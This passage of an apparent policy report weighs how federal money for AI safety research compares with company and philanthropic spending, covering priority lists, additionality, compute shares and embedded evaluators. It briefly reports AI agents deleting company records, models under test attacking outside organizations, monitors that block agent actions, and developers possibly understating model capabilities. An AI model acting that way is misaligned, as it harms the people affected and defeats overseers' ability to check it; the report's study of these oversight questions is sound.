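In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists published a list by Kraprayoon of three priorities: understanding and testing unexpected behavior in AI models, securing the hardware that runs them, and preparing for large numbers of AI agents. These priorities closely match the survey's results but don't independently support them, because Kraprayoon also co-wrote the survey.

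The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) sent *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) to the White House in response to the request for suggestions. It recommends research on robustness, reliability and interpretability for national security, along with standards and tests for AI models. It also recommends more computing power for university researchers, preparation for rapid progress in AI, and work combining AI with biotechnology. Only part of this list is safety research. The biotechnology work, for example, could speed up drug discovery, which is a benefit of more capable AI.

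The Institute for Progress, which studies innovation policy, gave the House Science Committee its list of priorities in October 2023. *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (Watney, 2023) lists interpretability, defensive cybersecurity, better tests, and ways to train models without exposing private data. Watney proposed an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to map the inner workings of AI models. On security, he cited Anthropic's chief executive, who admitted that a foreign government determined to steal the company's model weights would succeed. The list predates the wide use of AI agents, which probably explains why it omits them.

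The table shows which problems each source favors. For the survey, it includes the 15 most promising areas and marks the expensive security problems separately.

| Source | Testing and evaluation | Interpretability | Robustness and security | AI agents | Cars, drones and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mostly expensive | Yes | Too few ratings |
| White House, 2027 memo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but not safety |
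| AGORA, AI Action Plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but not safety |
| Kratsios and Vought, 2028 memo | No | No | No | No | Reliable robots |
| White House, security strategy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not safety |
| Kraprayoon | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| CNAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Watney | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Testing, interpretability and security each appear on at least six of the eight lists. The agreement is weaker than it looks because four of the lists come from one administration and two share an author. The broad labels also hide disagreements, since "security" can mean protecting a model from theft, preventing users from tricking it, or using AI to defend a hospital's network.

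In the survey, for example, checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th, with scores of 4.38 and 4.00. Finding the individual features and circuits inside a model, which is closer to Watney's mapping project, ranked 60th, with scores of 3.43 and 3.17 from six or seven people who disagreed sharply. An agency that follows the experts would test existing methods before paying for a very large map.

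### A rule that counts what companies already fund

Importance and tractability are not enough to rank problems for public money, because companies may be about to solve a problem anyway. Additionality, the share of publicly funded research that would not have happened without the public money, corrects for this:

priority = importance × tractability × additionality

Suppose an agency has $10 million and is choosing between two projects. One would develop more tests of whether AI models can help hackers, and it scores 5 for importance and 4 for tractability. The other would work out how much of a self-driving car's safety record still counts after a software update, and it scores 3 for importance and 4 for tractability. Multiplying these scores, without additionality, puts the hacking tests ahead by 20 to 12.

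Now suppose AI companies already pay for most of the hacking tests they need, so only 20% of the grant would add new research. Car companies neglect the work on software updates because competitors could use the results for free, so 80% of that grant would be new. The scores become

hacking tests: 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 4.0

software updates: 3 × 4 × 0.8 = 9.6

These numbers are illustrative. The hacking tests would come out ahead again if more than 48% of their grant added new research, but agencies rarely know that percentage.

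Ratings from 1 to 5 also distort the comparison. A problem rated 5 is not worth exactly five times as much as one rated 1, and a disaster that would kill a million people can't score higher than one that would kill a thousand if both get a 5. Where officials can estimate the harm, they should use dollars. Suppose solving the hacking problem would prevent $2 billion of harm and solving the update problem would prevent $600 million. If $10 million of new research would raise the chance of success by five percentage points in either case, the expected benefits are

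hacking tests: $2 billion × 5% × 0.2 = $20 million

software updates: $600 million × 5% × 0.8 = $24 million

The work on software updates still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. Both projects are worth more than they cost, so an agency with $20 million should fund both.

People who disagree about the list of problems often accept the third factor. In their 2028 memo, Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to favor AI research that industry is unlikely to do, and to keep "gap maps" of important problems that funders neglect. CNAS lists a lack of commercial incentives as one of its criteria for federal funding. Watney argues that AI companies publicize the tests that make their own models look good, which leaves the public without a common standard. Research on shared safety tests would seem to qualify for money under the memo's reasoning, though Kratsios and Vought don't ask for it.

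Within one topic, the amount that public funding adds to what companies would do anyway can vary a lot. A company has good reason to test whether its own model invents facts, but it gains little from a fair comparison of its model with everyone else's. It may even lose from research on hidden abilities, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could benefit from understating what its model can do if a high score would bring stricter rules. Public money probably adds more when it pays for common tests and independent checks than when it pays for tests a company needs before a product launch.

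The foundation Open Philanthropy has given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, and in 2025 it planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of safety research. Federal grants for the same work would therefore add less, but they are still needed. Of the 31 survey respondents who favored research on dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented researchers.

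By this rule, shared methods for testing AI models are a strong first choice, because most of the lists include them and no company can keep all the benefit. Research on agents that belong to different companies also ranks high because, as Kraprayoon says, nobody is clearly liable when they fail together. Protecting model weights is harder to rank. Companies want to protect something so valuable, but few could pay for years of research on keeping out a foreign intelligence service, and $10 million would fund little of it. Fixing a fault in one company's car or chatbot ranks near the bottom, however serious the fault.

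### Present harms or future catastrophes

One argument for working on present harms is that they can be counted. Researchers can use crash records, for example, to check whether a new method for cars helps. Nobody can check whether a program reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe that did not happen. Experts disagree so widely about that chance that a funder can justify nearly any budget by choosing which expert to cite. People harmed today also have a claim to help that doesn't depend on a forecast. Watney considers public worries about bias, errors and secrecy in current models entirely justified. The survey has no scores for fairness or privacy.

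Supporters of funding work to prevent catastrophes reply that even a tiny reduction in such a large risk is valuable. At the government's value of a life, a $100 million program breaks even if it prevents seven road deaths, or if it reduces by about 1 in 48 million the chance that all Americans die. Supporters also argue that companies have little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them, and that a government that waits for proof of the danger may start too late. CNAS adds that if AI does transform society, research that assumed rapid progress in AI would be most useful just when the country most needed it.

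The figure of 1 in 48 million shows how little a program would have to achieve, but it isn't evidence that any particular program would achieve it. Research on future systems may also prove useless if those systems work differently. These are reasons to favor catastrophe research that can be tested on current models. Monitoring agents is a good example, because researchers can learn from the real errors that monitors catch today, such as an agent deleting a company's records. The summer's incidents, in which models under test attacked outside organizations, also make the division between present and future harm less clear than it was when the survey closed in early 2025.

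People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will still want to fund work on road safety and other present harms first, and better research methods will not settle that disagreement. Agencies could help by stating the probability they assume, so that Congress can see how much their ranking depends on it.

### Physical machines or frontier models

One argument for funding research on physical machines first is that its methods are further along. Engineers can define a collision, prove some properties of a drone's controller and test a backup system in flight, while researchers on AI agents are still trying to find out whether tests predict behavior at all. Federal agencies already decide which cars and aircraft may operate, so they could use better evidence immediately. Private money is also much scarcer for the shared methods that small drone makers need than for AI as a whole. American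 companies invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to CNAS, about 46 times what federal agencies reported for AI research in 2025.

Kraprayoon argues the opposite. Car crashes are visible, and customers and courts punish manufacturers for them, so manufacturers will work to prevent them. Failures inside frontier models are harder to see, and addressing them may require expensive basic research that brings in little money soon. Thousands of companies can also run the same AI model at once, so one fault can spread much further than a fault in one type of drone. Private investment in AI is large, but that doesn't weaken this argument, because most of the money goes to making AI more capable.

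Kraprayoon's argument applies much better to a carmaker's own faults than to methods the whole industry could use, which have the same spillovers as shared tests for AI models. None of the three think tanks considers shared methods for cars and drones separately, and the survey had too few ratings to score them. The absence of these methods from the lists is therefore weak evidence that they deserve less money.

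At the scale the survey used, an agency could fund both sides. Funding all 15 of the most promising areas at $10 million each would cost $150 million over two years. If agencies moved 5% of their AI research money to security and reliability, the low end of what Kraprayoon suggests, they would have about $236 million over the same period. The remaining $86 million could pay for eight projects of the same size on cars, drones and robots. Funding both would be much harder if Congress also wanted a large program to protect model weights, or if the agencies could not find enough good researchers for 23 projects at once.

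## How does the safety research of companies compare with publicly funded work?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models probably spend more on safety research than the federal government. They have the newest models and can act within days on what they learn. But they choose which results to publish and have little reason to pay for methods that would help their competitors. Publicly funded researchers can publish more freely, but they usually work more slowly and with much less computing power.

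### What companies spend

No leading AI developer publishes how much it spends on safety research in dollars, and neither does the driverless taxi company Waymo. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, divides their expenses into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety research.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that about 6% of the company's research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September.

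*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research, and 6% of the research half went to safety, safety computing would come to roughly $1.2 billion a year. Paying customers accounted for some of the spending in the first half of 2026, but at most 27% of it, so the research share could be higher. A research share of 73% would put safety computing at about $1.75 billion a year, and a share of 25% would put it at $600 million. Even the lowest of these figures is more than the few hundred million dollars that all federal agencies together might spend on safety research.

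The comparison may overstate Anthropic's safety research, because the company labeled the work itself, on a best-effort basis, and some of it may be routine testing that a federal agency could not count as research. But the estimate also leaves out salaries. Safety research tends to need less computing than training a new model, so Anthropic warns that the computing share does not show its total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An auditor would struggle to determine whether the comparison is fair, because Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool and does not assess it by individual workload.

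In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%.

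The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year. At that pace, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the amount for 2026.

Companies spend far less on research they share. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and helped start its AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers. The fund began with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. On the middle estimate above, Anthropic alone spends that much on computing power for safety research in about three days. This fits the economic argument that companies pay for work on their own products and underfund shared methods.

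### What companies publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, counted 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, mostly from recent years. A language model read each title and estimated whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, but the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do.

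Readers pointed out that the count missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site, which could explain some of the decline. They also noted that DeepMind does much scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. Finke accepted the first criticism and had already warned that a blog post at one company may represent much more work than a post at another.

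The most serious problem is that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects. If it publishes half of the safety projects and one in 20 of the capability projects, it will release ten safety papers and nine capability papers. Safety would then make up about 53% of its published research but only 10% of its projects.

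Counts by topic are more useful, because they show which safety problems interest a company. Anthropic lists its posts by team on its *Research* page:

| Team | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 |
| Frontier red team, which tests the limits of models | 39 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Societal impacts | 30 |
| Engineering | 30 |
| Economics | 28 |
| Science | 20 |

The first three teams do most of the technical safety work and account for 53% of the posts. But some red team posts mainly report measurements of what a model can do, so a strict definition of safety research would exclude them.

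In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on how several AI agents behave together, or on designing AI systems to be safe from the start. They did not expect companies' incentives to do this work to grow much, and thought it might progress slowly without money from governments or philanthropists.

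Their forecast now looks slightly too pessimistic, because an Anthropic fellowship program supported the 2026 experiments on teams of Claude agents. But those agents all ran on one company's models and worked for one employer, and a team like that is a product Anthropic could sell. Any one developer would find it harder to justify studying agents from competing companies. Federal agencies have no matching count of their own.

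### A model of how a company divides its computing power

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled what could happen if an AI company moved more of its computing power to safety. The company divides its computing among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

The model covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. At the start, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

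Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger at every later moment:

danger per month = (risk from using current models + risk from building stronger ones) × e^(−S)

Each time S rises by about 0.69, the danger halves. More computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. The speed of learning, compared with its speed at the 5% share, is

1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

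The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated computing, such as what the company discovers by studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

With the starting shares, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then lets a regulator move computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If safety research gets a constant 14.8% of the computing power, the chance falls to 58%. If it gets more than a third at first and drops back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the end point, the chance falls to 51%. Starting early works better because the findings protect against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less, since the company has less computing power and weaker models to offer them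 at that stage.

These percentages follow from assumptions, not measurements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also took from it the judgment that better precautions would lower the risk to 40%, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have this effect. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts. In one test where the danger continued, a fixed plan that cost customers the same amount left the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

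The 5% starting share is also an assumption, and it may be too high. Anthropic's 6% was a share of research computing, not of all computing. Safety gets about 3% of the total if research takes half of it, and 4.4% if research takes 73%.

The model does not include government research, but the sums in it are large compared with federal budgets. At a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% would take about $3.9 billion a year. Federal agencies reported about $3 billion for all their work on AI, robotics and networked physical systems in 2025. A government that wanted this increase would probably have to require companies to make it rather than fund it.

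The company could also take the computing power from capability research. In the model, this delays better AI systems, which is a loss for customers, but gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. Gan finds this option cheaper whenever capability research uses more than 64% of the computing. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 suggest that its share may be above that level, but this is uncertain because the 73% that went to purposes other than paying customers also includes free users and the company's internal use.

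### Access to systems and choice of topic

Anthropic has argued since its early days that effective safety research requires close contact with the most advanced AI systems. Without it, researchers may work slowly, and they may also spend years on the wrong problems, because some failures appear only in the newest models and others disappear before a grant ends.

The sepsis experiment with teams of AI agents supports this argument. Teamwork greatly reduced detection with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, but made little difference with Sonnet 4.6. University researchers who could test only Sonnet would have concluded that teamwork hardly mattered and studied something else.

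Companies also have records of real use that nobody else can collect. In August 2026, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by the AI agents on its own systems, IT之家 reported. A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions. A second monitor, which checks finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of the most urgent. Researchers could use these cases to study whether tests predict real behavior and how many of the cases were false alarms.

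The industry's argument is much weaker for methods that do not depend on a particular model. Researchers at Stanford developed Reluplex, a program used to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance software, without access to any company's secret systems. A monitor that holds large payments until a person approves them works with any agent. Companies are also partly responsible for the lack of access, since they could grant it to more outsiders. They have some good reasons not to, such as the risk that someone will steal or misuse a model, but they also want to stay ahead of competitors.

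A company with the best access may still have no reason to choose the topics most useful to everyone else. NSF's grants for safe learning-enabled systems included one for a Princeton project on monitors for both self-driving cars and home robots. A driverless taxi company would gain little by paying for the home robot work. An agency can also require researchers to define and measure the safety of a whole system, as NSF did, while a company can stop once its product works well enough to sell.

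Researchers inside companies may notice new problems first, while public funders are freer to choose problems that many companies share. Public funders who never hear from company researchers could easily fund outdated work. Better contact between the two would remedy this, though a company's list of urgent problems will still tend to leave out those that mainly affect its competitors.

### Speed and continuity

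Companies can investigate a problem quickly. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its test incident in July 2026, Anthropic had searched its own records and begun to report what it found. Federal funding can take longer. By early December, Congress had not approved the budget increase proposed for CAISI for the fiscal year that began on October 1.

Speed matters less for research that needs several years, and companies have a mixed record on such work. OpenAI's team had a four-year goal but lasted ten months. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned, warning that the world was in peril, according to *One week in AI safety* (2026). One resignation doesn't show that the team's research suffered, but a small field can lose a lot of knowledge when a leader leaves.

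Public funding has not been dependable either. NSF's safety program planned only two years of new awards, and in 2026 the agency held back money that Congress had provided for research. A university team with a three- or four-year grant is less exposed to changes in product strategy than a company team is. Its greater risk comes when the grant ends, because the program that funded it may no longer exist.

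### Waymo's study of its own cars

Self-driving cars offer the clearest example of useful safety research by a company. Kusano and colleagues (2025) published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The study covers miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human crash rates for similar vehicles on similar roads in the cities where Waymo operates, which is fairer than using the national average.

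Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected at the human rate (95% confidence interval, 39% to 99%). They had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections (interval, 87% to 99%). The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than humans.

These are strong results for injuries, but the study covered too few miles to settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Waymo also changed its software during the period, so the figures describe a series of versions rather than the one on the road today. The comparison for minor injuries depends on an estimate of how many crashes by human drivers go unreported to the police.

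All the researchers worked for Waymo, which gains customers and permits if its cars look safe. However, they took their crash data from reports that NHTSA requires companies to file, and Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can repeat much of the analysis. Waymo supplied the money and expertise, and the federal reporting rule made the result much easier to trust. No comparable rule produces public records of errors by AI agents, so if a developer published a similar comparison for its agents, readers would have to rely on the developer's own count.

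### What companies leave out

In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI companies should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's own reports show how hard this is for a company with secrets to protect.

In a risk report a month earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. The nonprofit evaluator METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested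 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version.

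Publicly funded researchers can also report results selectively. DARPA's account of the camera monitor on a test aircraft describes the obstacle the monitor found but omits how many it missed. University researchers have reasons to prefer positive results, which are easier to publish. But they do not usually need a sponsor's permission to publish embarrassing results, and agencies can make publication a condition of a grant.

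### Outside assessors in the companies

By late 2026 the two largest independent American AI developers had both agreed to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works on more limited terms with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

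The companies gave up some control over what these assessors publish, but not all of it.

| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the assessors can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Redact non-public information, but not veto a report | Publish conclusions, disclose that redactions occurred and say whether important findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Limit access and publication more than for METR | Publish within those limits |
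| Four assessors at OpenAI | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | Publish independently on an agreed topic |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic could not silence METR. In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

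Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its research speed could help another do the same. But the redactions also mean that outside scientists have to trust METR's judgment. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, so other experts might well have reached a different conclusion.

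An assessment's reliability depends on more than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Outsiders cannot repeat a test if its main evidence is secret. A public program could help by developing tests that assessors would run the same way at every company, making the results comparable even if some details stayed hidden.

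The assessors' independence also has limits. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But an evaluator that wants to keep its access to a company has some reason to avoid a bitter dispute with it, even if someone else pays its salaries. METR now works inside both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of each. A federal assessor with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, but it would need staff who understand the newest models. CAISI has had trouble getting permission to hire enough of them.

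Voluntary commitments could spread the practice. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent auditors and a board committee to oversee their findings. The accord does not specify what share of computing power should go to safety research, Gan points out, and companies would need to keep better records before an auditor could check that share.

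### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

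A grant-funded university team that found a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards could publish it and hope that the company responded, while researchers inside the company can take the same finding to the person who decides when training begins. This direct use of results is perhaps the best reason to want safety research inside companies, whatever the government funds elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime and can make the eventual training run more productive. Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so progress can be faster afterwards, as Gan's work on pauses describes. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company fixes an important security problem before it trains a more dangerous model.

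Anthropic alone made this decision and can reverse it. Neither METR nor CAISI can order a longer delay. If a competitor pulled ahead in December, Anthropic would have to choose between the remaining weeks of safety work and its market position.

### Philanthropic funders

Philanthropists are a third source of money, and they often pay for work that neither companies nor agencies want to fund. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It planned to spend $40 million on safety research in 2025, which was more than the roughly $24 million in federal programs that clearly exist for safety, but only about 3% of the middle estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing for safety.

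A foundation can approve a grant without waiting for Congress, and it doesn't need the research to improve a product. It can also fund evaluators so that they don't depend on fees from the companies they assess. Foundations sometimes add to public money, as Open Philanthropy did when it offered to fund a quarter of NSF's program on safe learning-enabled systems. That arrangement let NSF use its scientific reviewers and gave the foundation a wider choice of universities to support.

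Philanthropic funding is not always independent of AI companies either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A donor with such ties may know the field unusually well, but also stands to gain when the company does. Readers of a study funded by such a donor should be able to see both the donor's knowledge of the field and the financial interest.

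Private funding can disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund began making grants for AI safety and other causes in early 2022, with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some researchers never received grants they had been promised. Federal appropriations are slow and political, but they do not depend on the wealth of a single family or company.

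## Does public money add research, and which forms of funding work best?

A federal grant can pay for safety research that nobody else would have done, or for research that a company or foundation was about to fund anyway. Economists call it crowding out when public money replaces private money or only bids up the pay of scarce researchers. In medicine and energy, public grants have usually added research. Economists have not yet made comparable measurements for AI safety, where a few rich companies compete with universities for the same small group of researchers.

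### The evidence from other fields

Economists can't measure how much research grants add just by comparing companies that won them with companies that did not. Agencies try to pick the best projects, which might have succeeded without help.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, dealt with this by comparing small energy companies that narrowly won a federal grant with companies that narrowly missed one. Department of Energy officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and a separate decision set how many would win. A company just above the cutoff should therefore resemble one just below it in everything except the grant. A later report for the Department of Energy (2019) used the same method on rankings from 1995 to 2013.

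The first grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of getting venture capital, an increase of nine percentage points according to the National Academies. Patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by at least 30%. The effects were larger for companies that were short of money.

A larger second grant of about $1 million had almost no effect. Howell's own summary of this research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, attributes much of this to the program's rules. Companies could not change their business strategy or be mostly owned by investors, and almost 40% of first-round winners did not reapply. Winners with venture capital were especially likely not to reapply, so the government had to choose from weaker candidates.

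Health research offers a similar natural experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. If ten applications on one topic score close to the cutoff, about five should win, so a topic where seven win has received a windfall. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies. They counted all related private patents, including those that did not build on NIH work, so the estimate accounts for any research that companies dropped in response to the funding. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. However, patent counts don't measure how many treatments resulted, and many patents are worth very little.

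*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that government money for military research led companies to spend more of their own on research, and that productivity rose. The study used data on industries in many rich countries and on companies in France. If a government and its aircraft makers both spend more on research in the same year, they may only be responding to the same new technology. The economists therefore used changes in military research spending that they could predict from national military budgets, which tend to follow wars and threats more than opportunities in a particular industry. However, a government that pays for more fighter research often buys more fighters too, so companies may have invested because they expected orders, which a grant for testing AI agents does not promise.

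Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy. They classified every major change in research appropriations at five federal agencies since the Second World War and focused on those that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy. After an increase in nondefense research, business productivity rose gradually, and the effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. They estimated that each extra dollar in the nation's stock of public research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year, a return of 140% to 210%.

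A rough calculation shows where such a large number comes from. The stock of nondefense public research is worth about 3.9% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs 0.039% of GDP. Their estimates imply that this raises business output by about 0.06%. Treating business output as if it were all of GDP, the return is

0.06% / 0.039% ≈ 1.5, or about 150% a year

These results depend on a small number of large budget changes, with NASA receiving the most money, and many other things can affect an economy over 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not reach a conclusion about defense research. Private research spending rose only slightly after increases in public nondefense research funding, so public money did not replace private spending but attracted little more of it.

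Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists can't grow quickly, so part of any new money goes to higher pay for existing scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee used a national survey of workers to show that scientists' pay rises with government research spending, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without grants also have to pay their scientists more, and may do less research as a result.

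Civil, mining and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, did not get these raises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article that discusses the study. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore an unlikely explanation, although military orders for aircraft could have raised pay along with the research money. Goolsbee's correction applies most to studies that measure research by spending. It matters less for Azoulay and Howell, who counted patents, because a raise alone would not produce patents.

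### Few researchers and high pay

AI safety research has much in common with the defense laboratories Goolsbee studied. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, and universities can rarely match what leading AI companies pay.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, all at companies, who cost $500,000 each. The government adds $100 million, hoping to pay for 200 more. If only 50 more people have the skills, there is now $600 million for 1,050 researchers, and the cost of each rises to about $571,000. The government's money then pays for 175 researchers, but 125 of them used to work for the companies. An official who counts the researchers paid with public money would report 175 new jobs, although the field has grown by only 50.

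The move could still be useful. A researcher who leaves a company's secret project for a university may publish methods that everyone can use, and one who used to make models more capable adds to safety research by switching. But the program could even set the field back if it mostly hires people who were already doing good safety research and they lose access to the newest models.

Over several years, a program can increase the number of researchers by paying for training. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) suggest favoring younger scientists over equally good older ones, because grant recipients also gain skills and younger scientists have longer to use them. A program can also avoid bidding up researchers' pay by spending on computers. Safety researchers buy such a small share of the world's AI chips that a $100 million purchase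 would hardly change the price.

### A $100 million program at 80% and 30% additionality

In an earlier example, a one-year head start on a 1% cut in road deaths was worth $5.2 billion. If $100 million of entirely new research had a 4% chance of producing that head start, the expected benefit would be $208 million. The table shows how the expected benefit changes when only part of the research is new, assuming the chance of success falls in proportion.

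| | 80% additionality | 30% additionality |
|---|---|---|
| New research | $80 million | $30 million |
| Federal cost of each new dollar of research | $1.25 | $3.33 |
| Expected benefit | $166 million | $62 million |
| Expected benefit after Goolsbee's correction for pay | $111 million to $128 million | $42 million to $48 million |

Without the correction for pay, the program breaks even at 48% additionality. At 80% it is worth funding even after the correction, but at 30% it is not worth funding either way.

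If only 30% of a $100 million program adds new research, the other $70 million replaces money that companies or foundations would have spent on the research themselves. They can spend those savings on something else, so taxpayers lose more than the country as a whole does. But if a grant replaces an AI company's own safety budget, the company can use the savings to make its models more capable, and Congress will have indirectly paid for that.

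No one knows which column describes AI safety, and the answer probably depends on who gets the money. Howell found strong effects for small, young companies that were new to federal programs. NBER reports signs that grants replaced private investment at larger companies that won many awards, in both Department of Energy and Air Force programs. A small drone maker or a new company that tests AI agents resembles the first group, while Anthropic can pay for its own safety research. The figure for university research on methods that nobody can sell is probably closer to 80%, unless a foundation was about to fund it.

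The lag that Fieldhouse and Mertens found also makes it hard to apply the large returns from past science to research on a particular AI model, because that research may be useless in ten years. A better way to certify drones would still be valuable then.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some critics object that safety research helps companies build stronger AI sooner, and they have a good example. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgments of its behavior. The technique made language models more helpful and less offensive, and it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

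Greater use can cancel out a gain in safety. If a new monitor cuts an AI agent's serious errors by 20% per job, but companies trust the agent more and give it 30% more jobs, total errors change by a factor of

0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

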